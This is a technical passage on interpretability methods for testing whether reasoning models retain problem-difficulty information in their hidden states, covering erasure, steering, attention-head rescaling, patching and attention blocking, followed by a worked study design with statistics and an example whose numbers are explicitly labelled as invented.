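$$h' = h - c\,\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{+} (h-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{+} c}$$

The fraction's numerator is the best linear probe's estimate of difficulty, relative to the average. LEACE subtracts that estimate along $c$, which makes the smallest average change to the states of any linear edit that meets the condition.

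The toy state $(y + r,\; r)$ from the discussion of transferred probes shows how the methods differ. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first. Removing that direction leaves $y/2 + r$ in both entries, so a new probe still has an R² of 0.2. A second round of INLP removes the remaining information about difficulty, but also everything else in the state. LEACE subtracts the estimate from the first entry only, which gives $(r, r)$. This removes difficulty but keeps $r$, which the model may need for something else.

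Neither method removes non-linear information. In the product code $(a, b)$, each entry already has zero covariance with difficulty, so LEACE changes nothing. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes an eraser that replaces the linear probe with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to choose what to remove from each state.

Even the linear guarantee is limited. It applies to the data as a whole, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a property may still be readable within a subgroup. Difficulty could be unreadable across all problems, for example, but readable among geometry problems. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still separate easy from hard problems, as measured by AUROC, when both groups have the same average. If a score is 0 for every easy problem, 1 for two-thirds of hard problems and -2 for the rest, both averages are 0 but the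 AUROC is 0.67. Both methods also estimate their directions from a sample, so it is worth fitting a new probe to erased states and testing it on held-out problems.

To learn whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to erase it while the model runs. Erasing it at one layer and position isn't enough, because the next layer can recover difficulty from the prompt through attention. *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases a concept at every layer in turn. In a reasoning trace, the researcher would also have to erase it at every position. If accuracy or reasoning length then changes more than it does after removing random directions that hold as much variation, the model probably uses the erased information.

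### Why erasure leaves the path's shape alone

Gjølbye and colleagues used INLP to test whether the linearly readable part of difficulty explains its link with directness, their measure of how straight a path the states take. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming problems, three rounds of INLP cut the probe's R² from 0.215 to 0.012. The length-corrected correlation between directness and difficulty was 0.4829 before erasure and 0.4828 after. On mathematics problems, six rounds cut R² from 0.295 to 0.017, and the correlation changed from 0.1734 to 0.1737.

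Removing three directions out of 3,584 would barely change the path whatever those directions encoded, so the erasure result does not show that the states also store difficulty non-linearly, or that this remaining part shapes the path. If a share $s$ of a step's squared length lies in the removed directions, erasure multiplies the step's length by $\sqrt{1-s}$. If movement is spread evenly over all directions, $s$ is $3/3{,}584$, or about 0.0008, and each step gets 0.04% shorter. The distance from start to finish shrinks by about the same proportion, so directness, the ratio of that distance to the path's total length, hardly changes.

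Real movement isn't spread evenly, and three directions could hold much more of it. Even if they held 10% of the squared distance from start to finish and none of the movement in the individual steps, removing them would reduce directness by only about 5%. If the percentage were the same for every problem, the rank correlation with difficulty wouldn't change.

Gjølbye and colleagues also removed just the probe's direction and compared the effect with removing each of 100 random directions. In the reasoning model, the correlation never changed by more than 0.02%, and the change was never unusual compared with those from removing random directions. When removing almost any direction has no effect, the test can't show whether the probe's direction matters.

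The erasure also doesn't show whether the model needs the linearly readable information to solve problems. Gjølbye and colleagues describe editing saved states and recalculating the path, so the model never had to continue from an erased state. Evidence for a non-linear code would require a non-linear probe that still predicts difficulty from the erased states, with the controls described earlier.

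### Steering along a difficulty direction

Steering adds a push to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\sigma\, d$$

Here $d$ is a difficulty direction of length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the states along $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The researcher has the model generate answers at several strengths and compares them with answers generated after shifts of the same size in random directions. Without that comparison, an effect may only reflect the model's sensitivity to being disturbed.

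Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the weights of its difficulty probe on 500 MATH problems, with strengths from -3 to 3. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, especially at -3. Steering towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at a strength of 1, which raised it on hard problems.

Much of the improvement may come from preventing breakdowns. In their example, the model repeats a single word until it reaches the length limit, both without steering and at a strength of 3. At -3, it writes a short solution with some code and gets the right answer. They report a similar pattern on most questions. A model that stops repeating itself will score better whether or not the steering is related to difficulty. Steering in random directions might also stop the repetition, so this result from one small model is only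 suggestive.

Gjølbye and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along their probe's difficulty direction and along two control directions, one random and one at right angles to the probe's. They steered throughout the model's reasoning on programming problems, at nine strengths from -3 to 3. All three directions gave similar results. The correlation between corrected directness and difficulty didn't rise or fall steadily with strength, and average reasoning length stayed within about 5%.

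The test could have missed a moderate effect, though. At a strength of zero there is no push, so the three conditions should differ only by chance, yet their correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32, and their average lengths differed by about 4%. Those averages, 38,000 to 41,000 tokens, also exceed the study's stated limit of 32,768 per run. If the steering runs had a higher cap and many reached it, length had little room to change.

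Ishraq and colleagues ran a preregistered test on Qwen3.5-4B. While the model read each of 60 problems, they pushed the state of every prompt token at layer 15 by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. In later layers, the probe's estimate of log reasoning length rose by 0.187 when they pushed towards "hard" and fell by 0.186 when they pushed the opposite way. A push in a random direction moved it by only 0.012.

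If reasoning length had followed the probe's estimate, the two conditions would have differed by 0.26 to 0.37 on the log scale. The actual difference was 0.001, with a 95% interval from -0.099 to 0.111. This rules out a one-for-one effect, but an effect about a third as large is still possible. Accuracy didn't change either, so the push hadn't damaged the model.

One reason for caution about all three studies is that they steered along probe weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* notes that these weights don't generally point along the difference between classes. In the toy state $(y + r,\; r)$, pushing along the weights raises the probe's estimate by changing $r$ as well as $y$, which may produce a state unlike that of any real problem.

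Using the difference between average states avoids this fault, but it may not be enough. Nwadike and colleagues steered their arithmetic puzzle model toward correctness along probe weights, differences between averages, or directly optimized vectors. Steering turned some failures into successes and some successes into failures, and no method consistently improved accuracy on held-out problems. More frequent steering changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse.

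Steering a model along some directions can change how long it reasons. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered models towards greater confidence, which shortened their responses by 8.4% to 20.0% but lowered accuracy on harder datasets. Steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but shortened responses less. So the difficulty results can't be explained by length being impossible to steer, although the models and steering strengths differed.

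Steering along a single direction may also be too narrow an intervention. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* steered a model along directions from a probe that predicts whether the model carries an altered step's error into its answer. The probe predicted this behavior much better than steering could control it. Across 11,556 generations, steering along one direction never changed the behavior more than steering along random directions did. Steering along eight directions at the strongest setting changed the category of 14 of the 57 solutions that had carried the error forward (25%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 37%), and this was the best result from 66 settings.

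The difficulty readout of Ishraq and colleagues also uses many directions, so pushing along one of them may leave most of the signal in place. The null results make it unlikely that pushing along a single probe direction can control reasoning length, but they are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use difficulty information.

### Rescaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues intervened on the attention heads of the final layer instead of adding a direction. They kept one head at a time, set the others to zero, and measured how far the remaining head's output moved along the probe's direction for hard problems compared with easy ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 responded more to hard ones.

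They then doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth. This raised the probe's average estimate for problems of difficulty 3 from 2.7 to 3.8, while the reverse change lowered it to 1.6. Most of this effect is expected because they chose heads that write along the probe's direction in the same layer the probe reads, so rescaling those heads shifts its estimate.

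A stricter test used separate problems for training the probe, choosing the heads and measuring the effect. It also compared the selected heads with random heads and with heads of similar activation size. The table shows how the probe's estimate changed, and its middle column is for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Heads and intended change | Qwen | Distilled Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
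| Selected, towards easy | -0.135 | -0.653 | -0.273 |
| Similar size, towards easy | -0.158 | +0.537 | -0.056 |
| Random, towards easy | -0.370 | -0.073 | +0.010 |
| Selected, towards hard | -0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Similar size, towards hard | +0.064 | +0.833 | -0.030 |
| Random, towards hard | -0.139 | +0.039 | -0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the controls had much weaker or opposite effects. That holds only for the distilled model and Llama, and only when the aim was to make problems look easier. In Qwen, random heads lowered the difficulty estimate more than the selected heads did. When the aim was to make problems look harder, the selected heads lowered Qwen's estimate instead of raising it and barely changed Llama's. In the distilled model, control heads of similar size had more than twice the effect of the selected ones.

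The interventions also changed how much the models wrote, but the changes did not track difficulty. In the first experiment, making easy problems look harder shortened Qwen's answers from 809 to 692 tokens at difficulty 3. In the stricter experiment, making problems look easier shortened its answers by 108 tokens. Making problems look harder lengthened Llama's answers by 267 tokens. In the distilled model, both interventions gave shorter answers than rescaling heads of similar size did. Lee and colleagues list nine of the 18 possible comparisons between the interventions and their controls, and all nine are statistically significant.

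Length effects are hard to interpret here because the heads are in the final layer. In a standard transformer, that layer's output only feeds the prediction of the next token, and no other position attends to it. Rescaling these heads therefore changes word choice directly, which can make an answer longer or shorter without the model treating the problem as harder or easier.

### Copying a state into another run

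State copying, often called activation patching, tests how a hidden state affects the model's output in a different context. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs it on another prompt and replaces the state at the same layer with the saved one. The later layers compute from the replacement, so any systematic change in the output must come from it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied hidden states from step-by-step solutions into the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer. On average across 25 tasks, 17% of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, and 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it. Without copying, the models answered 46% and 52% of the questions correctly, so copying a state lowered accuracy on average.

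But some copied states held useful information. Turning the prompt's last state towards a direction built from that question's successful and failed states raised accuracy to 85% and 86%. Averaging these directions across a task's questions removed the benefit. The procedure used the correct answers to sort the states, so a question's direction may contain much of the answer.

This is a problem for studying difficulty, because copying a whole state also moves the topic, the numbers and any partial result. A narrower intervention would exchange only the linearly readable difficulty. Using the LEACE quantities, with $h_s$ as the source state and $h_t$ as the state it modifies,

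$$h_t' = h_t + c\,\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{+}(h_s - h_t)}{c^\top \Sigma^{+} c}$$

The edit changes the hidden state as little as possible while making the best linear probe read the source problem's difficulty from it. A suitable control would swap the same component between two problems of equal difficulty. If the model reasoned longer after receiving a harder problem's value at token 5,000, that would be good evidence that it uses the late readout.

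Copying hidden states can also show which positions carry information forward. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that reason in a few hidden steps without writing them out. When it changed one of the first two inputs and then restored the original states at the first three hidden steps, the models recovered much of their accuracy, so those steps must have passed on the intermediate result. Difficulty would be harder to track this way, because restoring states from a long trace also restores everything else they contain.

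### Blocking attention to the prompt

If a probe can read difficulty at token 5,000, the model may have carried it there through the reasoning, or it may have just attended to the prompt again. Blocking attention from late positions to the prompt can distinguish these cases. The researcher sets the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ to minus infinity for each late position $i$ and prompt position $j$, which makes the attention weight $a_{ij}$ exactly zero. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used the same method at every layer and head to stop the answer position from attending to the hidden steps or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%.

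To apply this to difficulty, a researcher would feed recorded traces back through the model, so that blocking can't change the text, and fit a new probe in each condition.

| Reasoning tokens that can't attend to the prompt | How difficulty can still reach token 5,000 |
|---|---|
| None | From the prompt, earlier reasoning states or the text |
| Token 4,001 onward | From earlier reasoning states or the text |
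| All of them | From the text of the trace only |

Suppose the probe's correlation with difficulty is 0.5 with no blocking. If it falls to 0.2 when tokens from 4,001 onward are blocked from attending to the prompt, the late states were getting much of their information directly from it. If the correlation stays at 0.5 in that case but falls to 0.2 when all reasoning tokens are blocked, the earlier reasoning states carry difficulty information forward. If it stays at 0.5 in both cases, the reasoning text alone is enough to produce that correlation.

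*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, explains that stopping the answer tokens from attending to the question removes only the direct route. Tokens in between have already attended to the question, and the answer can get its content from them. In the middle condition, a score that holds up under late blocking therefore shows that another route is sufficient, but the model may still attend to the prompt directly when it can.

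Blocking also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to difficulty. If the prompt normally gets 20% of a position's attention, blocking it makes the remaining weights grow by a quarter. Many models also give a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is, so that token should stay visible. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares its blocks with others that cut different kinds of connection in the same layers. Here, a good control would block a stretch of reasoning that gets about as much attention as the prompt.

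No published study seems to have blocked late positions from attending to the prompt and then measured how well they encode difficulty. The closest is probably *Beyond the Opening* (2026), which examines how a model's first generated token affects the length of its reasoning. Blocking attention to that token at selected later positions narrowed the gap between long and short traces. This worked better than blocking at regular intervals on logic problems, but regular blocking did better on programming problems in two of three models. The later positions evidently still used the first token, and they may use the prompt in the same way.

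## A complete test, worked through

Each test described so far addresses one explanation for a fading readout. Running all of them on the same problems takes little more work than running one, and the combined results can narrow down the cause.

The study below tests whether the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still encode human difficulty 5,000 tokens into a reasoning trace. The model is no longer new, but it is small and appears in both public datasets discussed below.

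### The design

The test uses the roughly 4,000 AMC problems with human difficulty scores that Lugoloobi and colleagues used. Human difficulty doesn't depend on the model, so one trace per problem is enough. A second trace for 300 problems shows how much a probe's estimate varies between attempts. If the label were the model's success rate, each problem would also need about 20 runs, separate from the trace that supplies the hidden states.

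Suppose half the traces, covering 2,000 problems, reach token 5,000. The study uses only those problems at every position, including the end of the prompt. It uses 1,500 of them for training and choosing settings, and 500 for a single final test. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 contests share some problems, so duplicates have to go on the same side of the split.

The reading positions are the end of the prompt and tokens 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000. At each position, the researcher saves 20 states from each of five evenly spaced layers, plus the state at the latest paragraph break. During reasoning, the 20 states are ten tokens apart, so they cover a window of 200 tokens. The saved states for 4,000 traces take up about 18 GB. Gjølbye and colleagues found that saving states during generation slowed it substantially, so it is better to generate all the text first and then run it through the model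 again to save the states.

The researcher tests five probes at every position:

- the linear probe trained at the end of the prompt, without refitting
- a linear probe refitted to one state
- that refitted probe plus a small MLP trained to predict its errors
- a linear probe refitted to the average of the 20 states
- the averaged probe plus a small MLP trained to predict its errors

The baselines are the words of the problem, the words in the same 200-token window, and shuffled labels. To see which signals the probes would miss, the researcher also adds linear and non-linear signals for shuffled labels to the late states and retrains the probes.

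How the probe is trained also has to be fixed in advance, because it can change the answer. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes to predict success from the same hidden states, but with different labels and training schedules. They compared the probes' scores on pairs of failed attempts, where one attempt had become irrecoverable partway through and the other had stayed recoverable. One probe scored the irrecoverable attempt higher in 76% of pairs, and the other probe did so in 40%.

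The study also needs a rule for calling a result negative. Bulut fixed the decision rules in advance but set no threshold below which an effect would count as negligible, so the paper describes its null results as "absences of detected gain". Here, the smallest correlation of interest is 0.30. This value is a judgment, and a lower one would require more problems. A probe succeeds if its entire 95% interval is above 0.30, fails if the entire interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. One probe beats another if it leads by at least 0.05 and the interval for the difference excludes zero, the same rule Subhnil and colleagues applied to AUROC.

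### Why the number of problems limits precision

Suppose a study averages some measurement over $N$ problems with $R$ traces each. If the measurement has a variance of $\sigma_b^2$ between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ between traces of the same problem, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

More traces per problem shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both. For the directness of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's paths on programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues found that about 80% of the variance was between problems. Going from one trace per problem to five would therefore cut the variance of the average by about 16% and make its confidence interval 8% narrower. Using the same compute for five times as many problems would make the interval 55% narrower.

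*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for success rates, using 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs per problem. For the median model, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. The runs used a low sampling temperature, which makes them more alike, so repetition could help more at the higher temperatures usual for reasoning models.

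Treating traces as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. If $\rho$ is the share of variance that lies between problems, $NR$ traces are worth only

$$\frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, the 32,768 solutions in Bulut's source data are worth about 160.

A bootstrap over problems gives intervals that respect this:

1. Draw 500 problems from the 500 test problems at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
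2. For each problem drawn, take its predictions from every probe, position and trace.
3. Recompute every score and every difference between scores.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.

Using the same draw for all the probes matters because the same problems tend to be easy or hard for all of them to rank. The difference between two probes' scores can be clearly above zero even when their separate intervals overlap.

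Zhou and colleagues checked several methods on simulated data with a known average success rate. Their 95% intervals contained that rate 93.5% to 94.8% of the time when they resampled problems, but only 60% to 72% of the time when they pooled all the runs as if independent.

When an item is drawn more than once, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives each draw a new identifier, so that the copies count as separate items. If the researcher also retrains the probes in each round, the split between training and test sets should still use the original identifiers. Otherwise, copies of the same problem could end up in both sets.

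The bootstrap can't make up for having very few problems. In the same study, which had 20 items, one effect had a p-value of 0.025 by the standard formula but 0.18 by the bootstrap, partly because a few resamples gave unstable estimates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard formulas based on the normal distribution are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that problems from the same source also cluster, and a sample from one source can't show how much results vary between sources. The intervals in this design therefore apply to new AMC problems, and a claim about mathematics in general would need problems from other sources.

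The intervals also treat the trained probes as fixed. Repeating the study with several random splits would show how much the scores depend on the choice of training problems.

### Two public datasets

Researchers can run part of this study without generating any text. The archive released by Gjølbye and colleagues covers 500 programming, 500 mathematics and 500 satisfiability problems, usually with five runs per model, and users can download parts of it separately. Its traces are up to 32,768 tokens long, so many of them should reach token 5,000. Researchers could add MLPs and averaged states to the linear probes Gjølbye and colleagues fitted.

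The archive's main limitation is its small number of problems. If half the programming problems have traces that reach token 5,000, only 250 can be used. Five-fold cross-validation would then train each probe on 200 problems, which is very few for an MLP, and a correlation near zero would have an interval of about ±0.12. The supplied difficulty label can't rank the 43 programming problems and 30 mathematics problems that none of the 32 models ever solved. Codeforces ratings would be a better label for the programming problems. Tests that read states at the end of the prompt or at every paragraph break would require running the model again, because the archive only holds states from every tenth token of the generated text. Tests that block attention would also require a new run.

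The data Bulut used has the opposite balance, with 256 solutions to each of only 128 MATH problems. Nishad Singhi released it as text, without hidden states. Bulut recovered them by running the text through a 4-bit model, whose top prediction matched the recorded token 90.6% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, because the text was sampled at an unknown temperature and even the original model would not always have ranked the recorded token first. Using the full-precision model would avoid this problem, and the run could continue past token 512, where Bulut stopped.

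With 256 solutions per problem, chance has very little effect on the measured success rates, and researchers can compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. But 128 problems are too few to look for a faint difficulty signal. Even if all 128 were used for testing, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.20 nearly four times in ten. With 500 test problems, it would almost never miss a correlation of that size.

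The archive is better for a pilot study, and Singhi's data is better for separating a problem's difficulty from the progress of an attempt. Neither can replace new traces on a few thousand problems.

### From results to explanations

The table assumes the probes worked at the end of the prompt. If they failed there too, the label or the training is the more likely cause, and the late scores can't show that anything was lost.

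| Result late in the trace | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The prompt's probe fails, but a refitted linear probe works | The direction moved, or the variation around it changed |
| Linear probes fail on one state but work on an average | The signal is faint at each position, or present at only some of them |
| Linear probes fail, but a non-linear probe works on one state and passes its controls | The code is non-linear |
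| Only a non-linear probe that reads several states works, and it passes its controls | Difficulty is spread over positions, or the code is both non-linear and faint |
| Every probe fails, but the same probes find planted signals of a known size | Any remaining signal these probes could detect is probably smaller than that |
| Every probe fails and misses the planted signals too | None; the test was too weak |

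More than one row can apply, since a signal can become fainter and change direction at the same time. No row establishes that difficulty is absent.

### An example with invented numbers

The scores in this example are invented. They are Spearman correlations with human difficulty on the 500 test problems, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Predictor | End of prompt | Token 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one state | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.83) | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) |
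| Linear probe plus MLP, one state | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.83) | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) |
| Linear probe, average of 20 states | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) |
| Linear probe plus MLP, average of 20 states | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.53) |
| Prompt's averaged probe, not refitted | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Words of the problem (left) or window (right) | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.71) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.30) |
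| Label ceiling | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The prompt scores are a little below the 0.83 to 0.87 that Lugoloobi and colleagues reported, as we would expect after dropping the problems with short traces. The ceiling is 0.97, the square root of the assumed 0.94 reliability of the human difficulty scores. Noise in the label therefore explains very little of the late decline.

The averaged probe shows that difficulty is still present in the late hidden states. A study that read only one late state would find a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 and might report that difficulty had been lost. The averaged probe beats the single-state probe by 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35), and the interval for its own score is entirely above 0.30. The increase is about what the averaging formula predicts if the unrelated variation has a correlation of 0.12 between positions. The MLPs add a negligible amount, so there is no sign of a non-linear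 code.

The refitted averaged probe also scores 0.33 higher (0.22 to 0.44) than the prompt's averaged probe, so either the direction that encodes difficulty has moved or the variation around it has changed.

The words in the window don't account for the result, because the averaged probe scores 0.23 higher (0.12 to 0.34) than a prediction from those words alone. The probe could still be relying on trace length. But if its correlation is 0.38 among traces of similar total length, then length explains only a small part of its score.

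Difficulty is still linearly encoded at token 5,000, but faintly and probably in a different direction. Even with averaging, the readout has fallen from 0.78 to 0.45, which is below the 0.66 that a predictor gets from the words of the problem. We can't tell from these results whether the rest of the information is gone or would reappear with a longer window.

If the linear probe on the average had scored 0.17 (0.08 to 0.25) instead of 0.45, with everything else the same, every linear probe would have failed, but the MLP on the average would still have reached 0.46. If a non-linear predictor using the window's words stayed near 0.22 and the MLP passed its other controls, the late states would hold difficulty in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Difficulty could be split between positions, or encoded non-linearly but too faintly to read from one state. Averaging the products of entries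 within each state would help to distinguish these cases, because it could detect a code based on such products at each position, but not one split between positions.

If the MLP on the average had also scored 0.17, every probe would have failed. Suppose the researcher then plants linear and non-linear signals with a correlation of 0.40, and the suitable probes miss them in only one attempt out of 20. The researcher could conclude that a signal of the planted kinds with a correlation of 0.40 or more is unlikely to be present. That is a much weaker claim than "the model has lost track of difficulty", but it is still informative given the score of 0.80 at the prompt.

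The text baseline can also change the interpretation. If it had scored 0.44 on the window's words in the original table, the averaged probe's 0.45 would still show that the late states encode difficulty. But that information could have come from the last 200 tokens the model wrote, so the result would not be evidence that the model had retained it from earlier.

### Mistakes that give the wrong answer

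Difficulty can wrongly appear lost if the test uses only the probe trained on the prompt, reads only one hidden state, uses a label that mostly reflects luck, or lets the set of problems change along the trace, as it did in David's study. An MLP trained on too few problems can add to the mistake, because its failure looks like evidence against a non-linear code. A learning curve can reveal whether there were too few. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, using 2,000 examples instead of 5,000 changed the results by at most three percentage points.

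A false finding that difficulty is still present often comes from giving the probe access to the prompt or the first few hundred tokens of reasoning, or from putting traces of the same problem in both the training and test sets. Choosing the best result after seeing them all has a similar effect. With no signal, the highest of 50 independent correlations would average about 0.10 with 500 test problems and 0.20 with 128.

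Progress through the trace is harder to rule out. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can estimate from hidden states how far along a trace is, though less well for long traces. A probe at token 5,000 could use this progress signal to identify the shorter traces, so the example also compares traces of similar total length.
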